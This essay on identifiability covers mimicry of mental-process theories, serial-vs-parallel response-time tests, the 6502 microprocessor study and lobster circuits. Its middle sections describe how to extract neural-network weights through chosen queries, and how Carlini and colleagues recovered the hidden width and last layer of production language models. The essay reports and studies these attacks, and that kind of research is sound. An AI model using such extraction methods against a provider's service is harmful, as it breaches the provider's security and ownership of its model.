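A rival theory can use any other code that preserves all the distinctions made by the original, so that some reversible translation f converts the original code into the new one. The rival encodes by applying E and then f. It transforms a representation by translating it back into the original code, applying T, and translating the result into the new code. It responds by translating back and applying D. When the original theory goes from x to T(x), the rival goes from f(x) to f(T(x)), so its state is always the translation of the original's state and it gives the same response. If each of its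 steps takes as long as the corresponding original step, its response times are the same too.

Anderson applied this to an experiment by Cooper and Shepard (1973), in which people decided whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells, rotates it a little at a time until it is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the propositional theory, the mind holds a list of statements about the letter's line segments, their lengths, and the angles of its main points from an axis. To rotate the letter, it changes those angles a little at a time. In both theories, people take longer to judge a letter that is tilted further. Anderson argued that assuming that the angles change gradually is no more arbitrary than assuming that a picture rotates gradually. This seems right, since a computer can rotate a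 grid through a large angle in one operation, so the picture theory also has to assume the gradual steps.

Anderson thought other criteria might help determine the number of codes but not their nature, and these criteria conflict. A theory with a single abstract code for pictures and words is simpler, but efficiency suggests at least three codes, because programming languages acquired separate structures for grids, sequences of characters and lists once programmers had to process all of these quickly. Anderson still thought psychologists should build theories, because a theory can make a wrong prediction, and if it does, every equivalent theory fails too.

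Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn both objected. In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Hayes-Roth rejected Anderson's conclusions and denied that the theorem supports them. He attributed fallacies to Anderson, including the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories. Suppose the propositional code records the strokes of a handwritten letter but not the small wobbles in the ink. The picture cannot be recovered from the statements, so someone who stores only the statements will confuse two letters that differ only in their wobbles, while someone who stores the pictures can tell them apart. Anderson's theorem explicitly excludes such cases, so it covers only rivals that keep the same information. Hayes-Roth held that real theories of imagery differ in ways that affect performance.

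Pylyshyn's objection, in his 1979 reply and related papers, was more about the steps between input and output. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he thought the main evidence for choosing between programs that behave alike was "relative complexity evidence". Two programs that give the same answers often differ in how much work each input takes. If people's response times rise and fall with the work one program needs, that is evidence for that program. This test can't rule out Anderson's rival program, which can take whatever time the original takes. But in the construction that always works, the rival has to translate back, transform and translate forward in the time the original needs for the transformation alone. Anderson admitted that knowledge of the brain might rule out such speed, but said nobody had that knowledge. He answered both critics in *Further arguments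 concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

Pylyshyn's point limits the theorem much as a bound on the number of states rules out Moore's impostor. If we knew a limit on how fast the mind's basic operations can run, we could rule out some rivals. But this doesn't help with the tilted letters, because changing an angle is at least as easy as rotating a grid.

### Changing two processes separately

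A better behavioural experiment can remove some of the ambiguity. The experimenter uses two items, rather than adding more, and makes each one easy or hard independently of the other. In the 1860s Donders estimated how long a mental step takes by comparing tasks with and without it. In 1969 Sternberg developed a method that slows or speeds steps without removing them, but it assumed that the steps were serial. Townsend and his colleagues worked out what results to expect if the steps were arranged differently.

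Suppose item A takes 100 ms when it is easy and 200 ms when it is hard, and item B does the same. The total depends on whether the person handles the items one at a time or together, and on whether the answer requires both items or either one is enough. The last column adds the times for both easy and both hard, and subtracts the two conditions with one hard item:

| Arrangement | Both easy | One hard | Both hard | Contrast |
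|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, both needed | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms | 0 |
| Together, both needed | 100 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms | −100 ms |
| One at a time, either is enough | 100 ms | 150 ms on average | 200 ms | 0 |
| Together, either is enough | 100 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | +100 ms |

When the person processes both items at the same time and needs both to answer, making A hard delays the answer, and making B hard as well adds no further delay. When the person processes them one at a time, each hard item adds its own delay.

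Real response times vary from trial to trial, and averaging them loses information. For example, the averages give the same contrast for both serial arrangements. Townsend and Nozawa's *Spatio-temporal properties of elementary perception* (1995) therefore applies the contrast to whole distributions. At each moment, the experimenter finds the proportion of trials in each condition on which the person hasn't answered yet, and computes the contrast from these proportions.

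In the table's serial arrangement where both items are needed, the contrast is −1 between 200 and 300 ms and +1 between 300 and 400 ms. These values cancel out on average but are easy to see in the distributions. In the serial arrangement where either item is enough, the contrast is always zero.

For parallel processing, the sign of the contrast does not depend on the shape of the distributions. Suppose that after 150 ms each item has an 80% chance of being finished if it is easy and a 50% chance if it is hard. When the answer requires both items, the chance that the person is still working is 36% with two easy items, 60% with one hard item, and 75% with two hard ones. The contrast is 0.75 − 0.60 − 0.60 + 0.36 = −0.09, which is minus the product of the two items' differences in the chance of being finished, 0.3 × 0.3. The same formula applies at every moment, so the contrast is never positive.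 When either item is enough, the contrast equals plus the product, so it is never negative. The method also identifies coactive processing, in which both items contribute to a single running total, because the contrast is then briefly negative before a larger positive stretch.

The most important assumption behind these conclusions is selective influence, which means that making A harder changes only the time for A. The change must also slow A across its whole range of times. People must use the same method in all four conditions, and the time for seeing the items and pulling the lever must not depend on difficulty. The parallel predictions above also assume that the two times are independent.

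The parallel process that shares its capacity violates selective influence, because a hard A takes capacity away from B for longer. If the answer requires both items, this process takes as long as the total work divided by the capacity, just as a serial process does, so this test can't distinguish them either. A task where either item is enough can. If the items need exponential amounts of work averaging 100 or 200 ms at full capacity, the first item finishes after 100 ms on average with two easy items, 133 ms with one hard item and 200 ms with two. The contrast is +33 ms, while a serial process gives zero. Combining the two tasks therefore distinguishes a serial process from a rival that fits all of Sternberg's data, although a less tidy rival might still be indistinguishable.

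Townsend and Nozawa reported strong evidence for parallel processing of simple dots in 1988. In 2004 Townsend and Mario Fifić applied the factorial method to Sternberg's question. They found strong evidence of serial processing in some cases and of parallel processing in others, with striking differences between individuals and between conditions that changed the timing of the items. There were already signs of differences between people in Sternberg's data, where individual slopes appeared to vary by about 8 ms around the average. An average across eight people can form a straight line even if they don't all search in the same way.

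Other tests also suggest that the answer depends on the task. In one test, people see five items together for 200 ms, or one after another for 200 ms each. A serial process should make more mistakes when the items appear together, because it has only about 40 ms for each. Experiments by Eriksen and Spencer (1969) and by Shiffrin and Gardner (1972) favoured parallel processing. Using a pattern-matching method, Snodgrass and Townsend found that people seemed to process complex patterns serially, with some sign of parallel processing for simple ones. Townsend concluded that any answer might hold only for the circumstances tested.

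### What recordings from the brain add

Anderson thought that seeing the brain operate on pictures or propositions would settle his question, but that the physiological evidence of the 1970s was far from showing this. The main finding was that the right hemisphere does better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones. This would also be true if both hemispheres stored propositions, with those about visual things on the right, or if the hemispheres used the same propositions with different procedures. A 1975 experiment by Patterson and Bradshaw supported the second explanation. People learned faces in the same way each time, but the right hemisphere had the advantage when the comparison was easy and the left when it was difficult.

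In *Mental rotation of the neuronal population vector* (1989), Georgopoulos and colleagues trained a monkey to move its arm at a right angle to the direction of a light, and recorded from cells in its motor cortex before it moved. The direction that the cells jointly indicated turned gradually from that of the light to that of the movement. This is direct evidence of rotation through intermediate angles, which response times could only suggest. It doesn't show whether the monkey's brain was rotating something like a picture or changing something like a number, because many cells together could represent either.

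Recordings can help distinguish serial from parallel search only if they show what happens to items that are still being processed. In vision this is sometimes possible, because objects to the left and right of where a person is looking mainly engage opposite hemispheres. Woodman and Luck (1999), in *Electrophysiological measurement of rapid shifts of attention during visual search*, recorded an electrical signal of attention at the scalp and found that it moved quickly from one side to the other, as a serial search predicts. Digits in memory aren't separated into left and right, so to follow each one, an experimenter would first have to find out which activity represents which digit. With a distributed representation, the same cells may represent several digits.

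## Recovering a neural network's weights from its answers

Several mechanisms fit Sternberg's response times because nobody knew what kind of machine was producing them. An investigator studying a neural network often does know, and its outputs can then reveal much more. Moore showed that one finite experiment can identify a machine, given only a limit on its number of states. Similarly, someone who knows that a system is a network of ReLU units, but cannot see inside it, can sometimes calculate its weights from its outputs to about ten decimal places.

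### Two neurons and two bends

A ReLU unit outputs its total if it is positive and zero otherwise. While no unit switches between the two, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output follows a straight line as an input changes. The network's function is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of straight pieces, and each corner marks a unit switching on or off.

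Take a network with one input and two neurons, f(x) = 2·relu(x−1) − relu(x−3). An investigator who doesn't know the formula asks for the outputs at three pairs of neighbouring points:

| Inputs | Outputs | Slope | Line through both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 and 2.1 | 1.8 and 2.2 | 2 | 2x − 2 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 5.9 and 6.1 | 1 | x + 1 |

The first two lines meet at x = 1 and the last two at x = 3, so if there are only two bends, they are at those points. The slope rises by 2 at the first bend and falls by 1 at the second. Two neurons that switch at 1 and 3, with outgoing weights of 2 and −1, reproduce all six outputs.

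The order of the two neurons and the scale of their weights remain unknown. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the function, and 2·relu(x−1) is the same function as relu(2x−2). The sign of each neuron is also unknown at first, because its bend is the same whether the neuron is active to the left or to the right. For example, 2·relu(x−1) and 2·relu(1−x) both have a bend at 1 where the slope rises by 2. They differ only by a straight line, since relu(z) = z + relu(−z).

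In this example, the flat stretch on the far left determines the signs. Each of the two neurons could be active on either side of its bend, which gives four combinations, with slopes on the far left of 0, −2, 1 and −1. Only the first matches the flat stretch. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional neuron, so twenty neurons have about a million.

An investigator can also miss a neuron. The function f(x) + relu(x−1000) gives the same output as f for every input up to 1,000. If any input is allowed, testing very large ones can reveal this neuron, but others can still go unnoticed. Adding 1000·relu(x−5) − 2000·relu(x−5.001) + 1000·relu(x−5.002) to f creates a spike of height 1 between 5 and 5.002 and changes nothing elsewhere. The spike leaves the slopes at 4 and 6 unchanged, so a search that compares only those slopes will miss it. A random input between −100 and 100 has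 one chance in 100,000 of landing on the spike.

### Reading deeper layers from corners

With two inputs, a neuron switches along a line instead of at a point. For example, relu(3a+4b−12) switches where 3a + 4b = 12. From a point on that line, an investigator can nudge a and then b and measure how much the slope changes each time. The two changes are in the ratio 3 to 4, the same as the neuron's weights. Many experiments use images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. With these inputs, the neuron switches along a flat surface with 783 dimensions, and one nudge per pixel gives all 784 weights up to a common factor.

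Unlike a first-layer neuron, a neuron in a later layer can have a switching line that bends. Suppose a first-layer neuron computes relu(a) and a second-layer neuron computes relu(relu(a)+b−1). The second neuron switches along b = 1 where a is negative and along a + b = 1 where a is positive. Its switching line therefore has a corner at a = 0, where the first neuron switches. If the weight between the two neurons were 2 instead of 1, the sloping part would follow 2a + b = 1. The neuron whose line bends is the later one, and the angle of the bend gives the weight between them.

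In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved that a deep ReLU network can often be recovered from its outputs. Researchers had widely assumed this was impossible because the outputs depend on the weights in such a complicated way. The proof uses each neuron's boundary, the set of inputs where the neuron switches between inactive and active. Apart from special cases that have probability zero, a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. If the boundaries of every pair of connected neurons cross, the boundaries determine the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the weights of the hidden layers, up to the order of the neurons and the scale of their weights.

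Their experiments covered less than the theorem. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. A small fraction of the second-layer weights sometimes stayed unknown, which is partly unavoidable. If a second-layer neuron is off whenever a certain first-layer neuron is on, slightly changing the weight between them doesn't affect any output. Adding noise to the outputs also defeats the method.

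### How many questions it takes

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the network as a cipher and its weights as the key. Cryptographers spent decades making ciphers that resist an attacker who can choose the inputs. Nobody designs neural networks to do this, so Carlini and his colleagues would find it "deeply surprising" if networks were safe from such an attacker.

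The method searches along a random line through input space, halving intervals until it finds the bends. At each bend, it calculates weights as if the neuron were in the first layer. First-layer neurons give the same weights at every bend they cause, while deeper neurons give scattered results, which the method discards. Once it knows the first layer, it can calculate that layer's output for any input and repeat the process on the second layer.

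Small errors grow along the way. In a simple version, an error of about one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third, so they added a step that sharpens each layer before moving on. The method gave these results, where the widths run from input to output:

| Layer widths | Weights | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 10–10–10–1 | 210 | 66,000 |
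| 40–20–10–10–1 | 1,110 | 230,000 |
| 80–40–20–1 | 4,020 | 370,000 |
| 784–32–1 | 25,120 | 600,000 |
| 784–128–1 | 100,480 | 3 million |

The last network recognises handwritten digits. Recovering it took less than an hour, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about one part in thirty million. For the smallest network in the table, Rolnick and Körding's method needed about 4.2 million questions. It failed in all ten attempts on a network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons. The new method recovered that network with about 140,000 questions.

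Kearns and Valiant had shown that some small circuits of threshold gates are infeasible to learn from outside, and later work extended this to investigators who choose the inputs. Carlini and colleagues' result is compatible with these proofs because they had a different kind of access. The proofs concern gates that are only on or off and inputs made of zeros and ones. Carlini and colleagues could enter any number and saw every output in 64-bit precision, so they could measure a slope by changing an input slightly. The difference matters even for a neuron that resembles Moore's combination lock. Suppose a neuron adds thirty inputs and subtracts 29. If the inputs can only be zeros and ones, the neuron switches on only when all of them are ones, which is one combination in about a billion. Someone who can enter other numbers can switch it on at the first attempt by putting a 2 in every position.

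The method also assumed that every unit was a ReLU and that the investigator already knew the number of layers and their widths. In general, finding the neurons' signs took exponential computing time, though not exponentially many questions. A group that included the cryptographer Adi Shamir later published a polynomial-time method.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that the layer plan is known. Their method guesses the width of each layer, starting from one, and continues as if the guess were right. If the guess is three too high, the weights it recovers for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. They believe theirs is the first complete recovery of deep networks in practice without knowledge of the layer plan. The method still assumes that the system is a fully connected ReLU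 network, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, and that its raw output is visible.

### A close imitation with the wrong weights

A simpler approach is to train a second network, the student, on the outputs of the first, the teacher. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, used teachers with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, whose outputs have no sharp corners to look for. The students had four times as many hidden neurons as the teacher, and a later step merged the duplicates.

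The researchers first queried a teacher network with 512 hidden neurons on the 60,000 digit images it had been trained on. The student networks imitated it well on those images, with an average squared error of about 0.0001, but their weights were wrong. On a scale where 0 means that two neurons' weights point in the same direction and 1 means they are at right angles, the average distance was 0.72. On pictures of clothes, the students' error was about 5. The teacher had 407,000 weights and constants, and 60,000 answers were not enough to determine them.

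More questions helped only if they made the teacher's neurons respond differently. Recovery failed with random noise that brightened some pixels and darkened others. These changes nearly cancel out when a neuron adds up 784 pixels, so its total barely moves. Rotating or flipping the images left some neurons unrecovered. But when Beiser and colleagues added noise that only brightened an image or only darkened it, the average distance fell to about 0.00000003 with 180,000 questions.

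### When a function fixes its weights

Whether a network's outputs determine its weights is a separate question from how many queries an investigator needs. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) partly answers the first question. It shows that for any layer plan with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer, there is a region of weight settings where the function determines the weights, apart from the order and scale of the hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron's scale can vary without changing the function, so the set of functions a layer plan can produce has as many dimensions as there are weights and constants, minus the number of hidden neurons. The smallest network in the table above has 231 weights and constants and 20 hidden neurons, so its set of functions has 211 dimensions.

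The theorem doesn't show how large these regions are, and a particular network may fall outside them. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) estimated how often networks with random starting weights have no hidden symmetries, meaning that their weights can be changed without affecting the output only by reordering neurons and rescaling weights. The experiments suggest that this probability falls towards zero as networks get deeper and rises towards one as they get wider and take more inputs. These trends don't settle what to expect of a network in use, because modern networks are both deep and wide, and training changes the weights.

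One hidden symmetry involves the signs of a neuron's weights. Every layer after the first receives the outputs of ReLU units, which are never negative, so a neuron there can be on for every possible input. Suppose that such a layer receives a single number y and computes 2·relu(y−1) − relu(y−3) + relu(y). The third neuron is always on and returns y. Reversing the first neuron removes a straight line from the sum, which the always-on neuron and a constant can restore, giving 2·relu(1−y) − relu(y−3) + 3·relu(y) − 2. The two expressions are equal for every y that isn't negative, so the network's outputs can't show which one it uses.

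*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) identifies all the weights that compute the same function for a class of networks with two hidden layers, excluding exceptional weight settings. Besides reversals like this one, a first-layer neuron's weights can partly vary without changing the output if every second-layer neuron is off along that neuron's whole boundary, because its bend then never reaches the output. The paper also constructs networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers, studied alone, has only one solution, while the whole network has several.

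Their analysis gives a polynomial-time test of whether two sets of weights compute the same function. Angluin's oracle answered the same question, but this test needs the weights of both networks, so it can't check a guess about a network whose weights are hidden.

The smallest network that computes a function is not always unique either. Grillo and Montúfar found ReLU networks that cannot be made narrower without changing the function, but whose weights can still vary continuously without affecting any output. Moore's machines, by contrast, have only one reduced form. A ReLU network's behaviour can still reveal something about its depth. For most architectures, some networks compute functions that no shallower network can match, however wide, unless the shallower network's weights take exceptional values.

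### The width of a production language model

These methods don't work on large language models. The models take tokens as input, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, and they use attention and activation functions other than ReLU. They are also far larger and give their outputs with limited precision. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked backwards from the output instead.

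The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers, the hidden state, into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of this list, called the model's width, is much smaller than the number of tokens. The LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

A toy model shows what follows. Suppose the hidden state is two numbers and the vocabulary is four tokens. The last layer gives token A the first number, token B the second, token C their sum and token D their difference:

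| Hidden state | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2, 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | −3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the scores will notice that C is A + B and D is A − B for every prompt. The table of scores therefore has rank 2, which means that every row is a combination of the same two rows. In real models, the rank of the score table can't exceed the width, and it equals the width if the hidden states vary in every direction and the last layer keeps those directions apart. In practice, rounding obscures the rank, so researchers look for a sharp drop in how much each extra direction contributes.

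Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, and five of the estimates were within one of the published width. The exception was GPT-2 small, with an estimate of 757 instead of 768. Its hidden states barely vary in the other eleven directions, so 757 is a fair description of how it behaves. With OpenAI's permission, they also found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two of its models, ada and babbage. OpenAI helped confirm that the approach worked, and both OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent it or make it more expensive. A developer could also mislead an investigator by adding directions that contain a little random noise, which made GPT-2 small look 1,024 wide.

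The same scores give the last layer's weight matrix W multiplied by an unknown square matrix G, but not W itself. For example, the toy model could store the sum and difference of its two numbers instead of the numbers themselves, and a last layer adapted to this would give the same scores. For a width of 1,024, G has about a million entries. Many models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, which narrows the possibilities for G to rotations.

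They saw no obvious way to continue to the next layer down, because the steps before the last layer are nonlinear. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that a better method wouldn't help much, because most of what lies below never affects the scores. His evidence is a toy model in which the hidden state has 64 numbers but the inputs to the layer below vary in only eight directions. That layer has 32 neurons with 64 weights each. Only the weights' effect along the eight directions matters, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights, or 87.5%, can change without affecting any output. The outputs don't determine the layer's width either, since adding two identical neurons whose outputs cancel changes nothing.

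The 87.5% comes from a choice in the toy model, which leaves 56 of 64 directions unused. If a layer's inputs varied in nearly every direction, few of its weights would be hidden this way. Khilar leaves a theorem about realistic models open. He also found that the scores contain information about the layer below. In one test they spread over 40 directions but lay on a curved surface with only about eight dimensions, much as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that needs a two-dimensional plane. That mismatch is a sign of a narrow nonlinear layer underneath.

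### A copy is not an explanation

Recovering a network's weights is consistent with Braitenberg's claim that many mechanisms always share the same behaviour. A program with two "if" statements computes f as well as two neurons do, so the outputs can't distinguish them. The investigator obtains one set of weights because assuming that the system is made of ReLU units excludes the program. A published design can often justify that assumption for a network on a server, but it is much harder to justify for a brain.

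Even when the assumption holds, recovering the weights gives a copy of the network, not an explanation of how it works. The copy of the digit-recognising network has 100,480 weights, each correct to about a billionth, and gives essentially the same output as the original for any image. But having the weights isn't enough for anyone, including the network's developer, to know whether the network looks for loops, straight strokes or something no person would think of, or why it might mistake one digit for another.

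The copy is still useful because it turns black-box access into white-box access, but it gives the investigator no new evidence about the function. If the outputs determine the weights, the two contain the same information in different forms. Anyone who has the exact weights but can't say what algorithm the network follows therefore already has enough data, and still has to work out the algorithm from the weights. Researchers have done this in full only for very small networks, such as ones trained on modular addition.

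## The 6502 microprocessor: every transistor visible, the design not found

Marr expected that recording from single elements of a computer would be unlikely to reveal what any of them was doing. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They analysed a simulated chip, whose design engineers know completely, with the standard methods of neuroscience and compared each result with the design. They had better access to the chip than any neuroscientist has to a brain, because they could read every transistor at every moment and change any of them, and the chip did exactly the same thing each time they ran it.

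The MOS 6502 ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's game console. The simulation covers 3,510 transistors that work as switches. The voltage on one of a transistor's three terminals determines whether current can flow between the other two.

Jonas and Kording treated three Atari games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play and had no joystick, so each behaviour was ten simulated seconds of a game starting up.

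An engineering student would explain the chip in levels. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and repeats. An instruction might add the contents of two registers, which store one byte each. The decoder then switches on the connections that send both numbers to the arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders for single binary digits, which are built from logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their analyses would lead to anything like this description.

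### Wiring and lesions

They began with the wiring diagram, which neuroscientists call a connectome when it covers a whole nervous system. An algorithm for finding cell types in nervous tissue sorted the transistors around three registers by what they connect to and how far away those connections are. One group stores data between ticks of the clock. Two others mostly work as inverters, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A fourth controls when the registers read data from a shared set of wires and when they write data to it.

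These roles are real, but the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, so the "types" differ only in their position in a circuit. The groups give no evidence that the chip fetches and decodes instructions.

Next came lesions, the equivalent of destroying one neuron at a time. Jonas and Kording jammed each transistor in the "on" position and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture:

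| Games that failed | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call the finding that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, that are not specific to any game. A neuroscientist might reason the same way about a cell, concluding that it was for one behaviour because destroying it abolished that behaviour and spared two others.

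Suppose that jamming one transistor stops the adder from carrying a 1 from the fourth binary place to the fifth. It still adds 3 and 4 correctly, but it gives 1 for 9 plus 8. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry while starting up, only Donkey Kong fails at that stage, though Pitfall might need the same carry a minute later. The games differ because of the programs on their cartridges, which aren't part of the processor.

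The 1,565 transistors whose lesions had no effect are not necessarily idle. The games may not have used them before the first picture, or the transistors may have been on all the time, in which case jamming them on changes nothing. Interpretability researchers face similar problems when they switch off one component of a language model and test it on a narrow set of prompts.

### Recordings from the chip

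For the remaining analyses, Jonas and Kording recorded the chip's activity without changing the chip. They counted each time a transistor switched on as a "spike", like the electrical pulse of a neuron.

A tuning curve shows how strongly a neuron responds to different values of a property, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single smooth peak, much like cells in the visual system. We know from the chip's design that none of the five they present is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

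They then looked for coordination among 64 transistors. Most pairs had little or no correlation, which suggests that the transistors act independently, but a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how many would spike together. Variables can depend on each other as a group even when every pair looks independent. For example, if two switches are set by coin tosses and a third is on exactly when one of them is on but not both, any two of the three look independent, yet any two determine the third. Experiments on real neurons have also found weak pairwise and strong collective correlation, which researchers have treated as a clue to how neurons interact. The chip's transistors produce nearly the same statistics, although they interact in a very simple way.

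Brain recordings often average the activity of many cells in a region. Similar averages over regions of the chip looked quite like brain signals. Each region had its own rhythms, and faster fluctuations were weaker, in roughly the pattern that some neuroscientists take as a sign that the brain keeps itself at a critical point between order and disorder. On the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about where information goes.

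Granger causality is a statistical test of whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal, beyond what the second signal's own past predicts. Applied to five regions of the chip, it correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits (which record things such as whether the last result was zero) and that the registers influence the accumulator, where arithmetic results go. But in Donkey Kong it also found an influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone without the design could not tell which results were correct.

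Finally, Jonas and Kording used all the transistors at once. A standard method of dimension reduction described their activity as a mixture of six signals. One followed the chip's clock, another the second phase of the clock, and a third the line that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. The 6502 does have a two-phase clock, but they recognised these signals by comparing the six with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and they had chosen six by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. Finding the clock also reveals little about what the chip does at each tick.

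All this was with about 1.5 gigabytes of data for every second the simulation ran, so more data would hardly have helped.

### How hobbyists recovered the circuit

The chip's designers drew it by hand. *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* reports that the paper designs were long gone by the time anyone wanted to preserve the chip. Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman recovered the circuit from the chips themselves.

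James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, describe how they recovered the 6502's circuit. They photographed the surface of a chip, stripped it down to its lowest layer, photographed that, and traced the outlines of every physical layer. They then used a few rules to derive the circuit from the outlines. For example, a strip of one material crossing a strip of another forms a transistor. They made eight errors in more than 20,000 components and corrected each along the way, and the model worked as soon as the tracing was complete. According to the project's website, Visual6502, the photographs and tracing took one person six weeks of spare time, while the simulation software took many months.

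A circuit is much easier to understand if you know the parts and their designers' conventions. In chips like the 6502, a logic gate's output wire has a weak, permanent connection to the power supply, called a pull-up, and one or more switches that can connect the wire to ground. If a gate has two such switches side by side, turning on either one lowers the output voltage, so the output is high only when both inputs are low. An engineer recognises this arrangement at once as a NOR gate. *Development of the MOS Technology 6502*, an article on the chip's history, describes a NOR gate in the arithmetic unit as having a pull-up at its output and two switches as its inputs.

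The team also relied on the conventions where evidence was missing. According to Jonas and Kording, it had no image of the layer that marks the pull-ups, so it inferred all 1,018 of them from the rest of the circuit.

Physics alone would not have settled what the gates compute. If a high voltage stands for 1, the gate above is a NOR, but if a high voltage stands for 0, the same gate is a NAND, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Someone has to know which voltage the designers used for 1, or work it out by comparing the circuit with what the chip does.

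For the 6502, that was possible because programmers already knew its instructions well. How a transistor behaves was also public knowledge, so only the level between the two was missing. The NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* lists some of what enthusiasts have since filled in, including the contents of the decoder, a table of all 256 instruction codes, and the timing of the paths that carry data through the chip.

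Jonas and Kording worked from this same circuit, so the data do not explain the difference in results. The hobbyists knew the chip would have registers, a decoder and an arithmetic unit, and could look for them. James and colleagues also had a different task, building a working simulation, for which they needed only the circuit. They note that static images of a circuit reveal "next to nothing" about how it operates.

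### Is the chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors and advise scepticism about generalising from one to the other. Neurons are analog, slow and massively parallel, and have far more inputs than transistors. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team of engineers designed the chip. But Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one kind of part, no randomness and far fewer components than most brains, and an experimenter can do anything to it. They see little reason to trust the methods on brains if those methods fail on the chip.

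That reply is weaker for lesions than for the other methods. They concede that a large mammal's brain has far more specialised regions than the chip does. A processor is a general-purpose machine that uses the same adder for every program, so it is nearly the worst case for any method that assigns functions to places. Damage to a part of the brain involved in vision may well show something true about vision. The tuning curves and rhythms are more worrying, because on the chip they looked as convincing as they do in the brain but were by-products.

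Another objection is that Jonas and Kording used the methods without hypotheses. A good experimenter would have designed tasks to separate one computation from another, whereas they watched three complicated programs start up. They largely agree. They write that lesions would have revealed much more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contains them. They could have run simple test programs on the chip, but chose not to because neuroscientists can't do the equivalent in an animal.

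Controlled inputs would probably have made a large difference. Someone who runs the same addition repeatedly, changing only the numbers, could see which wires follow the inputs and which follow the total. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" is therefore evidence about passive recording and untargeted damage, and less about what a person with full access to the internals could achieve. Its summary makes the same point, that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches.

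Testing hypotheses requires a way to generate them, though. Jonas and Kording point out that there are so many possible models of the brain that guessing and testing will find the right one only if the brain is fairly simple.

### Many circuits, one rhythm

A nervous system may not even have a single set of values to find. A small cluster of neurons in the lobster produces a rhythm in which three groups of cells fire in turn. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated it with three model neurons and seven synapses, the connections between neurons. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell, and chose five or six versions of each neuron. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

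About 4.05 million of the model circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. On all 15 measures, 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, were within the range of the real animals. These circuits included every combination of neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Only the synapse from the second group to the third had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. The researchers also chose a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and, for each, kept only the circuits that differed from it by less than 10% on every measure. That left groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and most synapses still varied over their whole range.

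The strengths have to suit one another, but none needs a particular value, so averaging measurements from several animals can be misleading. Suppose a circuit works when the product of two strengths is about 9. If one animal has strengths of 1 and 9 and another has 9 and 1, the averages are 5 and 5. Their product is 25, so a circuit with the average strengths wouldn't work.

A later model study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, also found similar rhythms across circuits in which seven of 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their permitted range. Prinz and colleagues caution that a real circuit also has to work when chemicals in the animal's body change its neurons, which may rule out many of the candidate circuits.

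For an outside observer, this is the same kind of mimicry that Townsend found in response times. Someone who can measure the synapses in one lobster can find that animal's values, but should not expect them to hold for lobsters in general.

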